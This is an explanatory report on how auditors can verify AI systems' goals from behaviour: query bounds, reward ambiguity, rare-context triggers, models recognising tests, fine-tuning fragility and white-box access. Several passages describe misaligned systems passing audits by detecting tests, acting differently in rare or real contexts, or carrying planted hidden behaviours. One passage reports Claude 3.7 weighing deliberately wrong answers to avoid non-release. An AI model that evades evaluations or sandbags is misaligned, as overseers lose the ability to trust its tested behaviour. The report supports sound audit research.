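Suppose a developer states that its coding system values a project at w1 × speed + w2 × safety, where speed and safety are scores the auditor can measure. If w1 = 1 and w2 = 3, a point of safety is worth three points of speed. Only the ratio w2/w1 affects the system's choices.

The auditor proposes two changes to a project and asks whether the system accepts them.

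1. The first change costs 2 points of speed and adds 1 point of safety. Under the stated weights it is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so the system should accept. If it does, −2w1 + w2 > 0, which means that w2 > 2w1.
2. The second change adds 4 points of speed and costs 1 point of safety. It is worth 4 − 3 = 1, so the system should accept this too. If it does, 4w1 − w2 > 0, which means that w2 < 4w1.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2w1 > 0, so the auditor can divide by w1 and conclude that w2/w1 lies between 2 and 4. A second pair of questions can narrow this range. If the system gives up 29 points of speed for 10 of safety, and 10 points of safety for 31 of speed, the ratio lies between 2.9 and 3.1. An auditor who knew only that the ratio was between 0 and 100 would need nine comparisons to get a range that narrow by bisection.

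No pair of accepted changes proves that the ratio is exactly 3. Narrow brackets also require questions about options that are nearly tied. In the last pair, the system gives up 29 or 30 points' worth of one thing for another and comes out only 1 point ahead, so a small scoring error could reverse its answer.

The inequalities also follow only if each accepted change makes the system better off. A system that cares about neither speed nor safety could accept every proposal. The auditor should mix in changes that the system ought to refuse, such as giving up 4 points of speed for 1 of safety. A system that answers by coin flip would get all ten such questions right about 0.1% of the time.

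### When the bracket misleads

If the utility function isn't linear, the bracket may hold only for projects like the tested one. For example, a system that values a project at speed + 30 × ln(safety) accepts both of the original changes at a safety score of 10, with gains of 0.86 and 0.84. At a score of 30, another point of safety is worth only about 1 point of speed, so the system refuses the first change. The auditor's certificate would be wrong for projects that are already fairly safe.

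Two questions are still enough if the auditor can assume that speed has a constant value and that safety has diminishing returns. The auditor asks whether the system would give up a point of safety for 4 points of speed at a safety score of 10, and whether it would give up 2 points of speed for a point of safety at a score of 30. If it accepts both trades, a point of safety is worth between 2 and 4 points of speed at every score from 10 to 30. The system with the logarithm would refuse the trade at 30.

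A third feature can make the test more misleading. Suppose the system also gives weight to praise from users, and each safety improvement in the test earns a point of praise while each loss of safety loses one. A system with weights of 1 for speed, 0 for safety and 3 for praise accepts both changes, because −2 + 3 = 1 and 4 − 3 = 1, so it passes despite giving safety no weight. If the auditor holds praise constant instead, the test correctly brackets the trade-off between speed and safety, but a system that would sacrifice any amount of safety for a little praise could still pass.

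The auditor therefore has to vary each feature separately. Two comparisons per additional feature are enough to bracket its weight relative to speed, so twenty features, including speed, take 38 comparisons. This doesn't help with a feature that the auditor hasn't thought of. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the human and the system share the same features. They add that the features can be complicated, such as the output of a neural network, and that a linear combination may still approximate the human's goals when the features don't match perfectly.

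An auditor who doubts these assumptions can use the earlier random test, which works for any form of utility function. The auditor would check 300 decisions from real use against the stated goals, instead of 300 bundles against a rule.

### What the auditor can ask

Brown and colleagues study agents that act over many steps. The agent moves between states, collects a reward in each one, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The agent is ε-aligned if, from every starting state, its policy earns at most ε less of the stated reward than the best possible policy. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

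They also assume that the agent is rational, meaning it takes only actions that maximise its own long-run reward. This assumption alone rules out no behaviour, because any behaviour is rational for an agent whose reward is zero everywhere. But combined with the assumption that the reward is linear in shared features, it lets the auditor predict behaviour in states the test didn't cover.

The auditor builds the test by comparing the best action in each state with every worse one and calculating how the expected feature totals differ. The agent passes if its weights give every difference a positive value. The changes (−2, +1) and (+4, −1) could be two such differences. The auditor can drop any requirement that follows from the others. An agent that passes is exactly aligned in that environment, even though the auditor still doesn't know its exact weights. For instance, if the environment never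 offers trades at rates between 2 and 4 points of speed per point of safety, every weight ratio in that range leads to the same choices.

The number of queries depends on what the auditor can ask. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that an action can lead to.

| What the auditor can query | Queries for exact verification |
|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 |
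| Its reward in a chosen state | At most k |
| Its long-run value for states and actions | At most k × (d + 1) |
| Its preferences between trajectories (sequences of states) | Depends on the environment |
| Samples of its actions | No finite number is enough |

With twenty features and actions that can lead to at most four states, the second and third rows give 20 and 100 queries. A language model has no such numbers to provide, so its replies to the first three kinds of query would be self-reports. Asking for preferences between trajectories only requires ordinary comparisons, and very few can be enough. In one of the paper's examples, an agent crosses a grid and receives 50 points at the goal, −1 on an ordinary square and −50 in water. Two comparisons verify the agent. One shows that it would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary squares, and the other shows that it would rather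 cross ordinary squares than water.

A failed test doesn't always prove misalignment. Suppose the stated goals rank two plans as equally good and a third as worse. An agent that likes the first plan best and the second least will choose well whenever the first plan is available, but it will fail a test question that compares the second plan with the third.

Observing an agent's actions can't verify exact alignment because the agent may choose partly at random. If it only occasionally takes a wrong action in some state, any finite number of observations could miss the mistake. An auditor with slightly more than ordinary black-box access, who can see the probability of every action in every state, can verify exact alignment in a finite environment.

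Brown and colleagues tried three methods of choosing the most informative states for auditors who see only an agent's actions. All three are designed never to fail an aligned agent, but they can pass a misaligned one. The best method checks the agent's actions in states along a few trajectories that would teach a learner the most about the stated reward. It was nearly always right in randomly generated grids.

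They also considered an auditor who can't write the desired reward down and has to infer it from a person's comparisons. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of these needed six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with real people's comparisons, accuracy was 72%. A short test can therefore be unreliable if the auditor infers the wrong goals, even when the system answers perfectly.

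### Two queries for every environment

Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify ε-alignment across every environment that has the same states and stated reward, even if the actions and their consequences differ. The theorem doesn't require linear features, but the auditor must be able to build any test environment and read the agent's entire policy in it.

The auditor first rescales the stated rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. Suppose one state is a delayed but secure software release with a stated value of 0.75, and the auditor allows an error of 0.05.

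1. In the first environment, α is 0.70 in this state. The agent should stay, which shows that it values the state at 0.70 or more.
2. In the second environment, α is 0.80. The agent should gamble, which shows that it values the state at 0.80 or less.

Each environment does this for all the intermediate states at once, with values of α based on their stated rewards. If the agent always chooses staying over gambling in the first environment and gambling over staying in the second, its rescaled rewards are within 0.05 of the stated ones everywhere. This applies the bracket from the speed and safety example to every state.

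The count of two therefore refers to complete policies. With 1,000 states, the two policies contain 1,996 relevant decisions, and a black-box auditor might have to observe each one separately. The test does save queries compared with learning, but fewer than it sounds, because the earlier learning method that Brown and colleagues cite needs a number of policy queries that grows only with the logarithms of the number of states and of the precision.

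The permitted error must also be small, because errors add up over many steps. The theorem allows an error of ε(1 − γ)/2 per state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that stays in the best state forever collects 100 points in total. To guarantee that misalignment reduces this total by at most 1 point (ε = 1), the auditor must keep the error per state to 0.005. A higher discount factor would require a smaller error.

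An auditor can describe the best and worst states to a language model but usually can't put the model in them. The model's answers then support a certificate only if the model believes the descriptions and chooses as it would outside a test. The next section discusses these conditions.

### Different goals behind the same choices

If the auditor can only watch a system work, very different goals may explain the same behavior. Suppose an agent can either patch a bug or rewrite the module, and patches pass the security review half the time. Rewriting is worth 4 points to the agent. Under goal A, a patch is worth 10 points if it passes and nothing if it fails. Under goal B, those values are reversed. Patching has an expected value of 5 points under both goals, so the agent patches either way.

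| Share of patches that pass | Patching under goal A | Patching under goal B | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 4 |

If better tools raise the pass rate to 90%, an agent with goal A keeps patching, while one with goal B switches to rewriting. The auditor could not have determined which goal the agent had from any record made before the change, however long.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out how much ambiguity of this kind remains for different sources of data. Goals A and B differ by what the paper calls S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. The paper proves that this ambiguity matters when the dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes) change. Whatever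 the original reward function, we can choose any expected rewards for the actions whose outcome probabilities changed, and some reward function will produce them in the new environment while remaining indistinguishable from the original in the old one. So even an auditor who knows the agent's complete policy in the old environment can't be certain what it is trying to achieve in the new one.

The theorem relies on rewards that depend on how an action turns out. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible. An auditor could argue for that restriction in some settings, but it would exclude any agent whose reward depends on whether its patch works.

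Potential shaping is another source of ambiguity, but a less dangerous one. An agent gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it might gain 9 points for entering and lose 10 on the next step, a loss worth 9 after discounting. The gain and loss cancel out, so the best policy stays the same in every environment with that discount factor.

The table shows what cannot be learned from some of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues analyse, assuming unlimited data from a single known environment.

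| What the auditor observes | Differences in reward that remain hidden |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any difference that leaves the best actions the same |
| Action frequencies, if mistakes are rarer when they cost more | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | Scale, some potential shaping, and rewards the agent can never reach |
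| Noisy comparisons between parts of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

The last row leaves the least hidden because the auditor can infer the strength of preferences from answer frequencies, again if the noise formula is right.

An auditor can therefore learn more by asking the agent to compare outcomes than by watching its actions. Asking "Would you rather have a patch that passes or a patch that fails?" distinguishes goal A from goal B immediately, if the agent answers truthfully. Observing the agent at two different pass rates would also distinguish them, which is why Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments.

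All these results assume that the auditor knows how the agent's goals produce its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this assumption is never exactly right for people, and that errors in it can distort the inferred goals. For example, an agent that keeps shipping insecure code may not value security, or it may value it but be bad at finding vulnerabilities. The auditor can't simply learn the goals and the decision process together from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann, cited by Skalse and Abate, proved that a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation always faces degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but get the goals wrong.

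### A known goal with unknown beliefs

An auditor who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its choices in a new environment, because they also depend on what the agent believes will happen there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how precisely an observer can predict those choices from past behaviour. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results, including the utility, but not the agent's model of cause and effect.

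In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. The developer now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The data don't show that the AI would choose treatment 1 for these patients, even though it seems the obvious choice.

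1. The 40% who already had good blood pressure contribute 0.4 to the recovery rate with treatment 1, and 0.2 with treatment 0.
2. The data don't show what the AI expects for the other 60% once the second drug changes their blood pressure. Under either treatment, anywhere from none to all of them might recover.
3. The AI could therefore expect a recovery rate between 0.4 and 1 with treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 with treatment 0.
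4. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 in the AI's view lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Because this range includes zero, the auditor can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the original data perfectly, one favouring treatment 1 by 0.6 and the other favouring treatment 0 by 0.4.

An auditor can certify the AI's choice when the original environment is more like the new one. If 80% of patients had already had good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the expected recovery rate would be at least 0.8 with treatment 1 and at most 0.6 with treatment 0. The auditor could then certify that the AI will choose treatment 1. In this example, certification requires more than two thirds of patients to have already had good blood pressure.

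Weaker assumptions widen the range. The lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the AI's predictions for the original environment can be off by up to 0.1 in the probability of any event. It falls to −0.64 if the AI pursues a substitute for recovery that is guaranteed to agree with recovery in only 90% of the cases where the patient recovers. Without any assumption about how the substitute relates to recovery, the limit falls to −1 and the data give no information about the advantage. The same is true if the AI knows that the environment has changed but the auditor doesn't know how. Observations from several environments can narrow the range.

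Bellot and colleagues' result for fairness is even more negative. They call a decision fair in the AI's view if the AI believes the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. For utilities between 0 and 1, the range of differences the AI might believe exist between these outcomes always has a width of 1, whatever the AI does. An auditor can measure whether decisions treat groups differently, but can't certify from behaviour alone that the AI believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

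### Inferring a distribution over goals

When several goals fit the evidence, an auditor can report how plausible each one is. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) do this for language models using Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of possible goals and gives more weight to those that better explain the data. They trained less toxic versions of several small and medium-sized models, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from its less toxic version.

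The method describes each output by a list of features and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. It treats the less toxic model's output as the preferred one in each pair, with Bradley–Terry noise to allow for exceptions, and infers a probability distribution over the weights. Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the region of plausible weights shrinks. They divide the data into five rounds and use the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next.

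For Llama 3.2 1B, the measure was −196 after one round and −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). This large drop combines the changes in all the weights. If the method uses one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal representation, the typical interval for a weight narrowed by only about 16%. Splitting the data into rounds can't reduce ambiguity by itself. An exact Bayesian calculation gives the same result whether it processes the pairs together or in five parts, so any narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation.

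The table shows how well the inferred rewards performed. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the inferred reward ranks the trained model's output above the original's. The last column is the chance that the inferred reward ranks a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would score 50% on pair accuracy and 0.50 in the last column.

| Goal and model | Pair accuracy | Good text above bad text |
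|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity, Llama 3.2 1B | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Low toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 3.2 1B | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 0.70 |

The inferred rewards contain information about the true ones, but they misrank about a quarter of the pairs. In some of these pairs, the trained model's output may really have been worse. Bou and colleagues also report that the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, but their Brier score of 0.053 seems too low for that error rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Each misranked pair has a squared difference of at least 0.25, so with 24.8% of pairs misranked, the score should be at least 0.062. One of the two figures must be wrong unless they were calculated on different data or in different ways.

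If the reward is a weighted sum of these features and the noise follows the assumed formula, the weight probably lies in the interval this method produces. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that those assumptions are false. In the earlier example with praise, an auditor who included only speed and safety as features would get a narrower interval around a ratio of 3 as data accumulated, even though the system gave safety no weight.

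The intervals can be too narrow even if the assumptions hold, because the method treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, and the data fix the sum of their weights to within about 0.1. If each weight had a standard deviation of 1 before the test, the correct standard deviation afterward is still 0.71, since a higher weight on one feature can make up for a lower weight on the other. The method would give 0.10. Bou and colleagues could not check directly whether their intervals contain the true weights, because their toxicity classifier isn't a weighted sum of the features.

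The uncertainty estimates are more useful as a warning about unfamiliar outputs. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the estimated variance of the reward distinguished the affected outputs from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. A toxicity classifier scored only 0.55 to 0.58. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with an output's distance from the training data. This correlation doesn't show that the inferred goals are right, because it is almost inevitable with a linear reward, whose variance grows with the size of the features.

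As a final check, they retrained the original model with the inferred reward. After two or more rounds of inference, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. After only one round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Pair accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an inferred reward is safe to use.

Most black-box auditors couldn't run this procedure unchanged, because the features come from the model's own internal representation and the final check requires training. They could compute features with a different model and compare the system's outputs before and after an update. The distribution would then describe what the update changed, which may be only part of what the system pursues. To test the distribution, auditors can offer the system trades that are favorable under nearly all the plausible weights. If the system repeatedly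 refuses such a trade, the assumed form of the reward is probably wrong, even if the intervals are narrow.

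## What can a passed audit miss, and does deeper access help?

An audit describes one version of a system in the situations the auditor tested. Its certificate may be correct and still mislead a customer whose kind of request was rare in the test. The certificate may also not hold in actual use, because the system behaves differently when it detects a test or because the developer has changed it since the audit.

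### Preferences that change in rare contexts

Suppose a coding system normally ranks security review above documentation, but reverses that order when a request mentions a demonstration for investors. Suppose also that such requests make up 1 in 10,000 of the queries the auditor draws from. A random sample of 1,000 queries then has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of including none of them. The auditor needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

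This matters because requests that are rare in the audit may be common in use. A start-up, for example, might mention investors in 40% of its requests. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how badly an auditor can misjudge such a system. The paper compares the system above with one that never reverses the order.

1. In about 90% of audits, the sample contains no request about investors, so the two systems give the same answers.
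2. The auditor has to estimate how often the system will get the order wrong for the start-up. The correct figure is 40% for one system and 0% for the other.
3. An estimate of 0% is off by 40 points for the first system, and an estimate of 20% is off by 20 points for both. Whatever the auditor says, the two errors add up to at least 40 points, so they average at least 20.
4. Because this happens in 90% of audits, the average error is at least 18 points for one of the two systems.

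Srivastava's general formula is (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where ε is the context's share of test queries, δ is its share of real requests, L is the difference the context makes to the average loss, and m is the number of queries. In the example, the formula gives a minimum error of only 9 points, because the proof leaves out errors that keep the estimate on the correct side of the midpoint.

The bound assumes that the two systems answer identically outside the rare context and that the auditor samples only from the test queries. An auditor who could draw from the start-up's own requests would have only a 0.6% chance of missing the context in ten draws.

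These limits apply to a passive auditor, who draws questions at random. An adaptive auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers, but Srivastava proves that this doesn't always help. In the proof, a hash function gives every possible input a number that looks random, and the system's behaviour changes on inputs whose number is below ε. These inputs have nothing else in common, so earlier answers don't help the auditor find them. If they make up 1 in 10,000 inputs, an auditor who asks 1,000 questions has at most a 10% chance of finding one, regardless of how they choose the questions.

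The corresponding bound on the error, (εL/4)(1 − mε), is only about 0.002 percentage points in this example, because inputs scattered in this way are on average as rare in real use as in any test. An auditor who reported a rate of zero would be nearly right. The theorem therefore limits an auditor's chance of finding the exception much more than it limits the accuracy of the estimated risk. To get a large risk that adaptive questioning can't find, Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic secret that the auditor doesn't know. The paper's extension to systems that differ only partly in the rare context is unreliable, because its formula gives zero where it should match the main theorem.

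Auditors can escape these bounds if they can name the rare context. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, bought by someone in a snowy region. An auditor who thinks of snow can test the car in it. An auditor of the coding system could likewise list 200 contexts, such as deadlines, programming languages and kinds of customer, and ask five questions in each. If investors are on the list, they come up in five of the 1,000 queries, whereas random sampling would include them in one audit out of ten.

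Adaptive questions help here too. If a long request with 16 unusual features gets an unexpected answer, and one feature is responsible, the auditor can find it with four more queries by removing half of the remaining features each time. But the list doesn't cover contexts the auditor hasn't thought of, and 200 contexts form 19,900 pairs, too many to test separately with 1,000 queries. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive questioning helps with ordinary systems, and notes that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have such hidden contexts.

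### When more tests add no information

Some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. More tests of the same kind would have produced more clean results. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out when AI tests have this problem.

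In their main example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if no test produces vulnerable code. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it benefits from vulnerabilities in released code. The table shows how much the company learns from a clean result under different assumptions. The last column is calculated from the company's initial 50% estimate.

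| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Writes vulnerable code 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Can't tell tests from real tasks, but takes the tests into account | 37% | 27% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% |

The 37% is the assistant's chance of passing at the vulnerability rate that is worst for the company. At a high rate, the tests would almost certainly expose the assistant, and at a very low rate it would do little harm. The expected harm is greatest at a rate of about 1 in 1,000, where the assistant passes 37% of the time and then produces about 10 vulnerabilities in the 10,000 real tasks. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead, the worst rate would be about 1 in 10,000. The assistant would still pass 37% of the time, but it would then produce only about one vulnerability.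 More tests therefore limit the damage, as long as the assistant can't distinguish them from real tasks.

All this assumes the company notices every vulnerability in the tests. If its reviewers spot only half of them, the worst rate and the number of vulnerabilities in real use both double.

In the last row of the table, the tests provide no evidence about what the assistant will choose to do after release. They do show some of its abilities, because an assistant that wrote secure code in a test is able to write secure code.

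The company can end up in the same position even if no test looks like a test. Some real tasks may be recognisably real, for instance because they include years of project history that no test has. Kovařík and colleagues show that if such tasks are common enough, a misaligned assistant can pass every test, however many there are, and still cause harm after release. With their numbers, and assuming the assistant gains only from vulnerabilities, this happens when more than about 1 in 1,000 real tasks are recognisable. With 10,000 tests, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000. A company that makes its test suite ten times larger may therefore learn less from a pass unless it also makes the tests more realistic.

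Kovařík and colleagues describe these models as basic illustrations and warn against treating results about a model as results about reality. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the thresholds.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the system plans strategically. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The auditor observes the system only in a limited set of situations.
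- The system can respond to cues that tend to accompany tests.
- Two different sets of goals produce the same behaviour in every tested situation, but not elsewhere.

No test in those situations can then distinguish the two sets of goals. The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, so the theorem doesn't show that such pairs of goals are common. It does explain why more answers from the same situations wouldn't help. They would only give the auditor more precise estimates of probabilities that are equal under both sets of goals. The two goals in the previous section that produced the same patching habit were indistinguishable for the same reason.

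A simulation in the paper shows how large the difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout but in only half of the layouts in real use. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, while the other takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second failed 0.008% of the time. In real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48.4% of the time. The second agent must therefore have failed in about 97% of the layouts without guardrails, so a single test without them would almost certainly have exposed it.

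Santos-Grueiro also proves that a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use only to the extent that its inputs reveal which is which. The paper states this in terms of mutual information, but the same reasoning gives a simpler version. If the best possible classifier can correctly label only 51% of an equal mix of tests and real tasks, no behaviour can be more than 2 percentage points more common in real use than in the tests. For the coding assistant, if 1 in 1,000 real tasks is recognisable as real and the rest look exactly like tests, the gap is at most 0.1 points, or 10 vulnerabilities in 10,000 tasks.

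Auditors can measure how recognisable their tests are by training a classifier to distinguish them from logged real tasks. If the classifier does well, the tests are recognisable and need work. If it does badly, the auditor has some reassurance but no proof, since the audited system may detect a difference that the classifier missed.

There is evidence that language models sometimes recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was told that a high score in biology would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model identified the situation as a test and considered giving wrong answers, but it then submitted correct ones. This case shows that a model can recognise a test, but not how often doing so changes its behaviour. The paper's evidence ends in mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to current models.

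### Certificates for models that will change

Developers often fine-tune a model after its release, training it further on new examples. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, ask what an audit of a model before fine-tuning can establish about it afterward. They call a model robust to a set of training examples if, after one training step on that set, it still gives no answer from a list of forbidden ones. They prove that no black-box audit can certify this robustness, even with unlimited queries.

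Two models can give identical answers but have different weights, and because training acts on the weights, the same training can change the models differently. Suppose two models value coding at 1 point and calculate the value of a security review by multiplying two weights. Model A has weights of 1 and 1, while model B has weights of 10 and 0.1. Both value a review at 1 point, so they answer every question about the trade-off identically. The developer then trains both models on one example that sets a review's value at 2 points. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the other weight. With a step size of 0.1, the result is as follows.

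| Model | First weight | Second weight | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, after the update | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| B, before the update | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B, after the update | 10.01 | 1.1 | 11.01 |

Before the update, no black-box auditor could have known that one exchange rate would barely move and the other would rise elevenfold. Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to the final layers of a neural network. They prove that for any forbidden answer and almost any training data, some version of the network behaves perfectly before the update and gives that answer after one training step. Larger networks have room for more such answers. In a short version of the paper, Bakman and colleagues put the maximum at h − 1 for a layer with h units.

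The definition of robustness is strict, because a model has to withstand a training step of any size. One of the unmodified models in the experiments broke down after the largest step tested, so a model that fails the definition isn't necessarily dangerous in practice. More importantly, an auditor can't tell a fragile model from a robust one by asking questions.

Bakman and colleagues showed this with deliberately fragile versions of two open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The table shows how often the original and the fragile Llama responded safely to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, before and after a single training step on harmless examples.

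| Data used for the update | Original model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Instructions used to make the model fragile | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other instructions from the same dataset | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Instructions from a different dataset | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

Unlike the networks in the proof, these two models are not exactly identical before the update, so a thorough enough test might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues show experimentally that such fragility is possible, but they don't claim that it is common in ordinary training.

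The theorem doesn't prevent an auditor from testing the updated model. If customers will fine-tune the model, the auditor can ask to fine-tune copies on typical data and test those. Some developers already let customers fine-tune models through an online interface without showing them the weights. But the auditor has to try several kinds of data. An auditor who fine-tuned the fragile Llama only on mathematics problems would have seen its score fall by 3 points, and might have passed it.

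### The case for deeper access, and a reply

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. White-box access would let them examine the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access would give them the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

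They argue mainly that a system has far too many possible inputs to test, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter. They point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. An auditor with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently by calculating which small changes to an input would make a bad output more likely. The auditor may also find evidence that a failure is absent, which is hard to get from outputs.

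Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but only on the questions the auditor asks. An auditor with white-box access can also test whether a classifier can predict from the model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model has no basis for treating the two groups differently on any question. In practice an auditor can try only some classifiers, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

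Cathy O'Neil, who runs black-box audits at her own company, rejected their criticisms one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She uses all the historical data she can get and checks how the system treated actual people, so she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter. She agrees that black-box audits don't locate the faulty component or explain how to repair it, but she sees that as the engineers' job. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find them. She also doesn't think the system's internal reasoning matters, as long as its decisions consistently pass a good set of tests.

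O'Neil's method deals well with two of the problems above. A log of a million real decisions would include about 100 from a context that comes up once in 10,000, and the system made them all in real use, so test recognition can't have distorted them. An auditor checking whether a hiring tool has treated applicants fairly over years of use would probably gain little from seeing its weights.

A certificate usually has to cover future decisions, though, and the system's internal reasoning can matter for those. A hiring tool that relies on applicants' postcodes might pass a discrimination test this year and fail it when people from different neighbourhoods apply. A new model has no logs of past decisions, and an updated model's logs come from the previous version. Logs also contain only the trade-offs that users happened to ask for. O'Neil's position is therefore strongest for audits of past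 harm, and Casper and colleagues' for audits before release.

Outside-the-box information may be the most efficient way to find rare contexts. If the coding system's training data included a batch of examples about investor demonstrations, an auditor who saw them would know to test that context and would need only a handful of queries instead of 30,000. Fine-tuning access addresses the problem of later updates, as described above.

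It is less clear that deeper access solves the problem of systems recognizing tests. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an advanced system might also behave differently when it expects auditors to examine its internals, although they think auditors with that access may be harder to mislead.

Srivastava gives a theorem in favour of white-box access, but most of the benefit comes from seeing real requests. The auditor uses a probe, a classifier that reads from the model's internals whether it is in the rare context. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time both inside and outside that context. The theorem then gives an estimate of the risk within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, from about 62,000 real requests and as many test queries. But an auditor who scored the system's outputs on real requests would get the same guarantee from about 740 of them, by the same inequality that the proof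 uses. Seeing real requests is enough to escape the lower bound, even without the probe. A probe would be more useful for harm that is hard to recognise in the outputs.

Developers worry that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box analyses through interfaces that prevent them from copying the weights, or in secure rooms at the developer's offices. They compare the on-site option to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities.

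### Planted behaviours and worst cases

AuditBench, a benchmark for auditing methods, consists of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted hidden behaviour. Across 13 tool configurations tested on these models, auditors did best with scaffolded black-box tools, which use other language models to write varied prompts for the audited model.

This result is compatible with the lower bounds, because the benchmark measures average success on particular behaviours, while the proofs concern the hardest system anyone could construct. A tool that always exposed 13 of the 14 behaviours and never the last would have an average success rate of 93% if the behaviours counted equally, but in the worst case it would fail every time. The planted behaviours also have topics that an auditor can guess, and a tool that writes varied prompts can quickly try many topics. Such a tool would do no better than random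 questions against the scattered inputs in Srivastava's proof.

The benchmark has only 14 behaviours, which also limits what an auditor can conclude from it. Even if a tool exposed all 14, and they were a random sample of the hidden behaviours in real models, the tool could still miss up to 19% of such behaviours at 95% confidence. The 56 models don't improve this figure much, because they share the same 14 behaviours. Nor are the behaviours a random sample, since researchers chose and planted them.

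The benchmark tests particular tools used by particular auditors, so it also doesn't show that white-box access is useless. Better white-box tools could change the ranking. An auditor with the weights can still ask every question that a black-box auditor can, so an ideal auditor would never do worse with the weights than without them.

Goyal and colleagues found that queries and computing power can sometimes replace each other. In some of the census audits, seeing the logits reduced the number of queries needed, so an auditor who can easily make more queries may not need the logits. But no number of queries can make up for missing access when the claim is about a future update, because the theorem by Bakman and colleagues holds even with unlimited queries.

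Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. A finding of no preference reversals is weak evidence if the auditors ran 1,000 random prompts, and much stronger if they also read the training data, wrote prompts for the contexts they found there, and tested several fine-tuned copies.
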